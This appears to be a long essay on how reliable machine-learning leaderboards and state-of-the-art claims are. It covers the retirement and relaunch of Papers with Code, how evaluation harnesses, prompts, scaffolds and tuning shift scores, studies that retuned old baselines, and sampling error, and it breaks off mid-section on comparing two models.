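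MetaLead labels each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation, so that readers can filter out the results they don't need. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels for the papers they both annotated. But in some papers the right label is unclear. One paper has four versions of a proposed model, with none marked as the main one, and another has a method that is called a baseline in the text and "Ours" in the table. GPT-4.1 labelled about 24% of proposed methods as variations.

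Most of the objection disappears if the database stores everything and the website shows only the best results until a reader asks for more. The remaining objection is the work of labelling. Ritzert compromised by keeping baselines and leaving out ablations, which comes to about 31 results per paper. That is enough to compare old methods across papers, but it would not help the eleventh team, because authors usually report a component's failure in an ablation.

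### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code kept growing under Facebook (now Meta), but its peak size is uncertain. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports 9,327 benchmarks and 79,817 links between papers and code. Codesota is a competitor that wants to replace the site, and at least the second figure looks wrong, because the file of such links in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has about 300,000 rows.

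The site closed in July 2025, on the 24th according to Coursera. Two days later, users noticed that its address led to a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A forum user called cqsyf wrote in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* that nobody had warned them. The address later led to Hugging Face's list of trending papers, which has no comparable leaderboards.

The data survived because Papers with Code had let anyone download all of it, including the results tables. Hugging Face hosts a public copy with files from the end of July 2025. Nobody can add or correct results in those tables, so they become more misleading with time. Someone who finds a table today may take its top row for the state of the art, although it shows the best result listed on the site in July 2025.

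Researchers who work on automatic extraction also lost a resource. Timmer and colleagues list several datasets, drawn from Papers with Code, for training and testing extraction programs. These datasets have the same gaps and mistakes as Papers with Code. SciLead and MetaLead do not have this weakness, but they cover only 43 papers.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new site under the old name, PapersWithCode. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and at the launch he was checking the results himself. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 results after a week. Anyone can submit a paper, and AI then adds its tasks, methods, code and results. A leaderboard can now include several metrics, so a reader can compare speech recognition systems on both errors and speed.

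Rogge began with models that Hugging Face's software library supports. That is a sensible way to get useful tables quickly, but models outside the library may not be added until later, and a table with 3,000 carefully chosen results gives little information about methods that didn't become popular.

Like the old site, the new one depends on one company. Hugging Face employs the new site's founder, hosts the old site's archive and runs the separate system of dataset leaderboards. If it withdrew its support, readers could lose the new site, the archive and the leaderboards at once. Rebuilding them would be easier than it was in 2025, because one researcher with a language model can now extract thousands of results, but someone would still have to check the results and keep the site running.

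## Test conditions the tuple leaves out

A program can correctly copy a score into the right table and still create a false comparison. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two published scores on the MMLU exam questions, 63.7 and 48.8. The model, task, dataset and metric were the same. The 15-point gap came from the evaluation harness, the software that prompts a model with test items, reads its answers and computes the score.

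A Task-Dataset-Metric tuple has no field for the harness or for many other conditions that can change a score. These include the exact model version, the prompt wording, the answer format, randomness in the model's output, the number of attempts, any extra training data and who ran the test. For agents, which use tools and work in many steps, they also include the program around the model and the money spent on the run.

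### Three ways to mark the same exam

Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains why, by comparing three programs that all ran MMLU. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. On a question with the options A to D, the programs used those probabilities differently:

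- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared only the probabilities of the four letters. The model got the point if the right letter came out highest, even if its most likely next word was something irrelevant, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's example.
- HELM let the model write its answer. If it wrote "Zygote", it got no point.
- The EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

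For a full answer *a* with *n* tokens and a prompt *q*, the last method adds up logarithms:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

Each extra token usually lowers the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the program divides by length. Unusual wording also lowers an answer's total, even when the model gives that answer's letter the highest probability. The prompts also differed slightly; for example, the EleutherAI harness left out the line that names the exam subject.

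| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 6.6 points on HELM's version of MMLU but loses by 3.9 on the EleutherAI harness's version. No fixed correction would turn one column into another, because the harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. GPT-NeoX 20B scores near the 25% expected from guessing in the first two columns and about eight points above that in the third. The harness's contributors later changed its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

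Harnesses also differ in whether they report perplexity per token or per word, as with Llama-2-7B earlier. For OPT-6.7B, another Meta model, Batzner and colleagues give 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. The same summed loss produces both values, so

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \left(\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right)^{N_{\text{tokens}}/N_{\text{words}}}$$

The exponent is the average number of tokens per word, which depends on how a model splits text. The two values imply about 1.05 tokens per word for OPT-6.7B, while those for Llama-2-7B (5.47 and 8.79) imply about 1.28, so the conversion between the two scales differs from model to model. Llama-2's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word, so the size of the improvement depends on the harness.

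### Small changes to the question

Even within one harness, the layout of a question can affect the ranking. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models of that time on MMLU in different formats. In some runs they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols. In others they always put the right answer in the same position, or hid the list of options and compared how probable each answer's text was. They highlight ranking shifts of up to eight places.

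Llama 2 7B shifted even more in their table. It ranked last of the eleven models on the normal test, with 41.8%, but first when the right answer was always A, with 66.4%. When the right answer was always D, it scored 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing. The model apparently had a strong tendency to answer A, which has nothing to do with knowing the subjects.

No real leaderboard puts every right answer at A, so the danger in practice is smaller than this experiment suggests. But Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options at random on three subjects. This should not affect the ranking, yet five of the eleven models changed rank. Minor rewording, such as "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", had little effect on the ranking.

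Most of those models were small and are now old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) ran a similar experiment on newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers added typing errors, spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to the questions, or had another model paraphrase them. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, and some swaps may be due to chance because the researchers ran each test only once. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to the spelling or spacing of words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5's score fell by 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

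Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid marking causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the right answer in meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

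This is good evidence that many of the reported effects were marking errors. But the problem remains on harder tests. On GPQA Diamond, the same correlation was only 0.50 even with the judge. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions, the result was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions.

A model used as a judge is also a test condition. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, re-examined AgentRewardBench, a benchmark that includes experts' verdicts on agents' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' verdicts, but GPT-4o ranked first by the verdicts of a GPT-4o-mini judge.

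If prompts affect rankings, people who choose the prompts can influence the rankings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests this on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find similar texts. The researchers used a language model to generate roughly 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks, then ran six small models on them. By picking the prompts, they could put any of the six in first place, including models that were last with the benchmark's default prompt.

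### Which model answered, and how many times

A model's name does not always identify the exact version tested. Some names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but a developer could update a model with an undated name, such as gemini-2.5-pro, without changing the name. The same model can also produce different output on different hosting providers' systems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes bugs and instability at these providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models.

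An API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model, may route requests between several models, for example by sending easy ones to a cheaper model. A leaderboard that lists such an API as one model could credit that model with another's answers. Users buy the service and not a particular model, so they need the service's score, which is a good reason to rank APIs in a buyer's guide. Such a ranking doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a new way of training models works.

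Chance also affects the output, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared four popular harnesses on GPQA Diamond and found that they used different prompts and temperatures. In its own tests, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature, which matches what most users get but may differ between models.

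Several attempts can raise a score considerably. Some benchmarks report pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, and others pass@4, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a customer, Huang found pass@4 to be 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than pass@1. The gain depends on how consistent an agent is. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both. One that has an even chance on every task, independently each time, also gets 50% on pass@1 but 94% on pass@4:

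$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^4 \approx 0.94$$

The higher number is useful if somebody can easily check the four attempts and choose the one that worked. Otherwise it overstates what the agent can do. A leaderboard that labels both numbers "success rate" mixes two metrics.

Differences in training data can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose one name-finding system is trained only on the CoNLL training set, and another is also trained on a million extra labelled sentences. If the second scores higher, the reason may be the extra data rather than a better design. MetaLead keeps such results apart, but most tables built from papers don't.

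### An agent's entry is a system

An agent's leaderboard entry includes a scaffold as well as a model. The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Huang lists the model, scaffold, tools, permitted actions, prompts, stopping rule, verifier and budget as parts of what a leaderboard ranks.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the scaffold across 2,420 runs of SmartGridBench, a benchmark about looking after transformers in an electricity grid. The experimenters connected the agent to its tools either directly or through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Independently, they varied the orchestration, which is the order in which the agent plans, acts and checks its work. Changing only the orchestration raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. MCP made the agent slower but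 no better. The result comes from an unpublished project report, so it deserves some caution, but a gain of 12 points without a new model would move an entry a long way up many leaderboards.

The best scaffold may also depend on the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set up a shared leaderboard for agents. One of its tests, CORE-Bench Hard, requires an agent to reproduce the results of published scientific papers. Batzner and colleagues use it to compare two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code:

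| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost of run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 | $17.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 | $17.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 | $2.50 |

Opus 4.5 scores lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with CORE-Agent but far higher with Claude Code. The percentages all fit a test of 45 tasks, so the last column uses that total. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 solved sixteen more, which is much harder to explain that way.

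The leaderboard's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists scores of 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with a more general scaffold. In December 2025, about a week after the operators released their first results for Opus 4.5, Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had submitted a much better result with Claude Code. The team checked it, corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved. A reader who had seen only the earlier results would have thought the benchmark was still hard for Opus 4.5.

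Huang says an evaluator must test each model with several scaffolds, and each scaffold with several models, to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Few leaderboards have that many combinations. Even entries that share a model and a scaffold can score differently because of the computers they run on. Engineers at Anthropic investigated a discrepancy between their scores and those on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Their own system stopped any task that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly, so an agent could fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

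### What a score costs

An agent can often score higher by reasoning longer or trying more things, so a buyer needs to know its cost as well as its accuracy. CocoaBench, another agent benchmark in the data collected by Batzner and colleagues, has results for GPT-5.4 with three scaffolds. Codex and OpenClaw would look equal in a table that showed only accuracy, since both reached 45.1%, but Codex cost an average of $0.70 per task and OpenClaw $1.00. Cocoa Agent cost $2.30 per task and reached only 36.6%.

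Some leaderboards already report test conditions. A current one from Snorkel AI measures how code deteriorates as an AI keeps working on it. Each row lists the model, the scaffold and its version, the cost, and the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra has two rows near the top. On one of the site's measures, it solved 31.6% of checkpoints at very high effort, for $3.87 per checkpoint, and 29.1% at medium effort, for $1.33. Someone with a large codebase may well prefer the cheaper setup. The two rows also use different versions of Codex, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

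Reported costs also need explanatory notes. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard page warns that its cost figures ignore savings from caching, where a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Prices also change, so a cost in dollars becomes outdated even if the score doesn't. Recording the number of tokens as well would let readers recalculate the cost.

### Who ran the test

Developers often publish their own scores and have an interest in high ones. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely. This is reassuring for a short multiple-choice test, but it may not hold for tests of agents, where a developer has many more choices to make.

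Outside testers also have to choose test conditions. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a complete rerun of MMLU to check model creators' scores. Every model received the same five examples per subject, and all but Claude received the same prompts.

A standard set-up makes scores comparable, but it can lower the score of a model that works better with other tools, as CORE-Agent seems to have done to Opus 4.5. If every company uses its own set-up, each model can be tested at its best, but nobody can tell whether a high score comes from the model or the set-up. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that independent auditors test each model both ways and publish both scores. That seems to me the right rule for large releases, though it means paying for two runs.

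### Every Eval Ever and the limits of better records

In June 2026, Batzner and colleagues published the most ambitious attempt so far to record these conditions. The format of *Every Eval Ever* has five parts:

1. The source of the result, including whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.
2. The model, and the service or software that ran it.
3. Settings such as temperature and the maximum length of output.
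4. The scores, with each metric's type, range and direction, and the uncertainty if known.
5. Optionally, the individual questions and answers. For agents this can include every use of a tool.

Converters translate the output of three common harnesses, including HELM and EleutherAI's, into this format. The public collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which originally came in 31 different formats. The model count is probably too high, because the list of most-tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

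Few fields are mandatory because a strict format would have excluded most existing results, so the gaps are a good measure of how people report scores. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, an average of 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the inference platform (the service that ran the model). Across all individual results, the platform is missing or unknown in more than 98%. That share is so high because 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers.

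Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce official HELM results with three older open models on 14 benchmarks. They compared individual answers as well as averages and found four kinds of problem.

On a test of matching product descriptions, none of the 1,000 questions were the same as in the official run, although their ID numbers were identical. HELM picks the questions at random with a fixed seed, which gives the same selection only if the rows are in the same order. A newer version of a standard data-processing library had changed that order, so the same seed picked different questions. Anyone who matched the results by ID would have compared answers to different questions.

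On a reasoning test, the model Pythia had an official score of zero because all its recorded answers were empty. It had produced answers, but they began with a line break, and the software cut off the text at the first one. In a new run, the answers were not empty and some were right.

The third problem was ordinary chance. On a test of factual knowledge with a temperature of 1, about 92% of the scores for individual answers agreed. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs give the same result with probability

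$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is below 1 unless the model always succeeds or always fails. Disagreement on individual answers need not change the average much, because errors in one run can offset errors in the other.

The fourth was the smaller disagreements, mostly in Pythia's answers, that none of these explanations covered. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software that ran the model caused them, but could not confirm it.

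These cases show how useful detailed records can be. The researchers needed the text of the questions to discover that the products differed, and without the answers, Pythia's zero would have looked like a lack of ability. But the records did not always show the cause. To find out which service had run Pythia, one has to check HELM's old logs or source code.

Patel and colleagues want agent leaderboards to require submitters to state each agent's architecture, reasoning mode and retrieval method, how tightly the prompt constrains it, and what checks its work. This would help with future results, since whoever runs the test can easily supply these details. For old results, the information may no longer exist, and a new format can only mark it as missing.

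Recording a difference in test conditions does not remove it. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B and labels them with their harnesses, so a reader can see why they disagree, but neither score predicts what another model would get on the other harness. Matching more conditions also leaves fewer entries to compare, and many leaderboards would have only one entry left if prompt, temperature, scaffold version and budget all had to match exactly.

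The only full solution is to rerun the models under the same conditions. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their collection would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model and $370,000 with an expensive one. These estimates assume short questions and answers and leave out the extra expense of agents, which can cost several dollars per task.

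## How a state-of-the-art claim is made

Rerunning every competing method takes so many resources that researchers who claim a new record often rerun only a few. They choose which methods to rerun, on which benchmark and how carefully, and those choices can put a new method ahead even if its central idea adds nothing.

A reader can take the words "our method is state of the art" in three ways:

- This run has the highest recorded score. Anyone can check that against the table, as far as the table is complete.
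- This system is better than its rivals. That takes a fair comparison, and a lead that is large compared with chance variation.
- This method caused the gain. That takes an experiment in which nothing but the method changes.

Metric learning trains a model to place pictures of the same thing close together, so that it can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes a widely cited 2017 paper that claimed huge gains. That paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird photographs, ResNet50 put the right species first 48.7% of the time, and GoogleNet 41.1%. The new system may well have been better than its rivals, but much of its lead probably came from the network rather than the proposed method.

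### From experiment to announcement

A state-of-the-art claim starts with the choice of a benchmark. In research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, authors can choose their own datasets, metrics, procedures and comparison methods. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* that many then claim to beat the state of the art without saying that the claim holds only under those conditions.

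A state-of-the-art claim depends just as much on which rivals a method is compared with. An earlier study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), re-examined CMN, a neural network that had beaten all its chosen rivals on three datasets. The test hides one item that a user liked, and a program succeeds if that item is among its top five suggestions. On data from the review site Epinions, CMN succeeded 42.0% of the time. A program that suggests the same popular items to everybody succeeded 54.3% of the time, but the original comparison had not included one. Weak rivals also affect later claims, because a new neural method can beat one that has only ever beaten weak rivals and still be worse than a simple method from the 1990s.

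Developers then tune the settings that must be chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's internal numbers move at each step. They train the model with several combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on a development set. Researchers do this for their own method throughout a project, but they may run a rival method with its default settings or just copy its score from an older paper.

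Authors put their best number in bold in the results table and repeat it in the abstract. Sometimes the abstract gives a more favorable comparison than the table. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) identifies three papers that gave their gain over a weak baseline in the abstract and their result against a stronger one later in the paper. A press release has even less room for such details, so a reader may see only "state of the art" and assume that the method caused the gain.

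### How tuning can decide the winner

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how much a score owes to the number of tuning trials. Suppose that each trial picks its settings at random, and call its score *V*. The expected best score after *n* trials is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right)$$

The best of *n* scores is at most *v* only if every score is, which happens with probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that every score is below *v* gives the probability that the best is exactly *v*.

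Method A, a hypothetical method that is easy to tune, scores 80 in half of its trials and 78 in the rest. Method B, also hypothetical, is hard to tune and scores 84 in 5% of its trials and 70 in the rest. The expected best score after n trials is then 80 − 2 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 84 − 14 × 0.95ⁿ for B.

| Trials for each method | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 |
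| 5 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| 25 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 82.9 |

A wins with 5 trials and B with 50. Both results are honest, and somebody who can afford only five trials should use A.

Unequal tuning is worse, because it can produce a gain even when the two methods are identical. If a team presented B as a new method under another name, and gave its own copy 50 tuning trials and the original 5, it could expect to report 82.9 for the copy and 73.2 for the original, a difference of almost ten points.

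Unequal tuning casts doubt on a comparison only when the winning method had more tuning trials, because its lead may then be due to the method, the tuning or both. If the winner had fewer trials, giving it more would not change the outcome, so the claim stands.

Dodge and colleagues also give a real example of a ranking that reverses with more trials. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network to sort film reviews into five grades. With fewer than ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. After 50 trials each, the network led by 40.5% to 39.8%. But the network's trials took more computing time, at 39 seconds each on a graphics card, compared with 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair, and ask researchers to report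 the whole curve of expected scores against the number of trials. In their sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language conference, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

A real team does not know the probabilities in the formula and must estimate them from its trials. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula's result is then biased and tends to be too low. If two trials score 70 and 84, for instance, the better score is 84, but the formula gives 80.5 because it allows for drawing the 70 twice. They also derived an unbiased alternative.

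### Studies that retuned old methods

Several teams have tested published claims by giving the old methods the same care as the new ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, did so for the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that was then a common baseline for language models. Its newer competitors were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design that a computer had found by automatic search. The researchers gave all three designs the same number of internal values and let a tuning program adjust six or seven settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. These are the perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, where lower is better:

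| Design | Best earlier result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 |

After retuning, the oldest design, the LSTM, went from last to first. It gained far more than the RHN, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned their model thoroughly. Melis and colleagues call such tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, Enwik8, the retuned models fell slightly short of the published record, though they had trained for only about a tenth as long as the record holder.

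Metric learning had an even longer run of apparent progress. Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006 that pulls matching pictures together and pushes others apart. Musgrave and colleagues tested it, along with 13 other methods published up to 2019, using the same network and image processing for all. Each method got 50 rounds of tuning on data separate from the test set, followed by ten training runs. The table gives how often the nearest picture was a correct match:

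| Photographs | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Thirteen years of work had improved scores by zero to four points. The gains had looked larger partly because a 2016 paper implemented the contrastive loss using only a tiny fraction of the available picture pairs. Most later authors cited that paper's low scores instead of running the method themselves. Many had also tuned their own methods on the test set.

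The larger study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues covered 26 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. The team could get code and data to work for only 12, so it could not test the other 14. It ran the 12 with the settings reported as best, and searched for good settings for each older method over 50 trials. Simple techniques, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, beat 8 of the 12. With established linear models added, the older methods beat 11, and the remaining neural method was clearly better on only one dataset.

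### What the 79% figure covers

Timmer and colleagues, in the paper that introduced MetaLead, cite McGreivy and Hakim for the claim that 79% of papers compare only against weak baselines. That figure comes from one small field, not machine learning as a whole. McGreivy and Hakim looked for papers that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compare its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to win and only 4 reported losing. They counted 60 of those 76 as using weak baselines, which gives the 79%.

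They had two rules for a fair comparison. The two programs had to be equally accurate or take equally long, because any numerical solver can run faster if it is less precise, and the competing method had to be efficient for that equation. When they were unsure, they gave a paper the benefit of the doubt, though the verdicts are still those of two specialists. They also reran ten results against stronger baselines, and the conventional method won in seven. This is strong evidence about this field, but it can't be used to estimate a percentage for any other field.

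### Weak baselines in language-model research

Similar problems have turned up in work on language models, most clearly in training. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. AdamW has long been the usual one, and papers on newer optimisers often claim that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten competitors separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimisers. No competitor was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest model the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

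Some of these gains were real, but much smaller than claimed. Even careful tuning did not settle which optimiser was best. Another team ranked the leading ones differently in a parallel study, and Wen and colleagues suspect the main reason was a difference in how much text each team's models processed per step. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline needs. It also describes the opposite mistake of running a new optimiser with AdamW's settings and concluding that it performs poorly.

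LoRA adapts a trained language model with little compute by training a small add-on. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. The paper also compared plain LoRA with nine of its successors on four models and four kinds of task. When each method had a suitable learning rate, their best results were all within 1 to 2% of each other.

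*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives one reason a fixed learning rate misleads. Plain LoRA receives a weak training signal at the start, while the signal in a variant called LoRA-GA is about 100 times as strong. At a very low learning rate, LoRA-GA therefore led by 64.1% to 52.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, and a paper that tested only that rate would have reported an 11-point advance. But at its own best rate, plain LoRA did better than most of the variants.

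Sometimes the faulty baseline is the model that the researchers started from. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Most of the seven reported a score for the starting model that was well below its official one. In several cases, according to the forum version of their analysis, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly. Better prompts and a better way of extracting answers from the model's output could have produced the same gains without any training.

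Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that reported gains for several small models on a mathematics contest were no larger than the variation in the starting model's scores between runs. These findings concern particular papers and small models and don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general.

### How researchers use leaderboards

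Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. All were students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and one researcher analysed all of them.

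Seven of the eight researchers chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. Seven knew that companies can tune models to a fixed benchmark, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes. Only the three language researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, and all three did. Researchers in human–computer interaction can use older models, and privacy researchers can point to formal proofs.

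Sadeghi and colleagues seem to overstate the paradox in their title, which is that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to narrow the choice. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and by its own count only three used them as a filter. The interviewers also showed everyone examples, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression. The sample was eight people from one network, so the differences between fields are at best something to test in a larger survey, as Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge.

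### The case for a public number to beat

Researchers found most of the weak claims above by comparing them with published scores. Melis and colleagues could show that an old LSTM outperformed newer designs because everyone had reported perplexity on the same text. Checking is much harder where researchers share fewer tests. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had to rebuild each paper's experiment separately, and they consider the variety of datasets and baselines one of the field's underlying problems. Dodge and colleagues credit shared test sets and public leaderboards with helping language research avoid some of the replication failures seen in psychology and medicine.

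A public score can also be wrong, and authors may then copy it for years, as they did with the contrastive loss. Unlike a printed table, an open leaderboard lets anyone correct this by entering a better-tuned version of the old method, which the next claimant then has to beat.

Leaderboards can also get outsiders noticed, as ImageNet did for the team behind AlexNet, but this is harder for a small group when a record takes thousands of tuning trials. One researcher in *The Trust Paradox* complained of having to compete with Google's resources, and reviewers had asked why the work did not use larger models. Listing the number of trials beside each score would help. A group that wins with five trials against a rival's 1,500 has made the stronger case for its method, but readers can't see that from the scores alone.

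## Sampling error and the inflated score of the winner

Even when researchers tune two methods equally well, the winner may owe its lead to luck. A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a slightly different selection might have put another model first. This uncertainty, called sampling error, affects every score on a leaderboard. The top score also tends to be too high, because the highest of several uncertain scores is likely to be one that luck has raised.

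### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains *N* of them, drawn independently at random. Each answer scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent answers add up, and averaging *N* answers divides their total variance by *N*². The score therefore has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Its square root is the standard error:

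$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points. In about 95% of cases, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or 3.8 points here. At the same score, the standard error would be 6.1 points on 50 questions and 0.4 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

The formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This assumption fits most uses of a score, since few people care about those 500 questions in particular. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions two exceptions. One is a driving test whose questions are public, where the aim is to know exactly those questions. The other is an important open problem, where a model's solution matters even though the sample size is one.

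Questions are often not independent, so the formula's result is too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

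### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models with scores near 75% had each answered their own random set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.9, or 2.7 points. One model would need to lead by about 5.4 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

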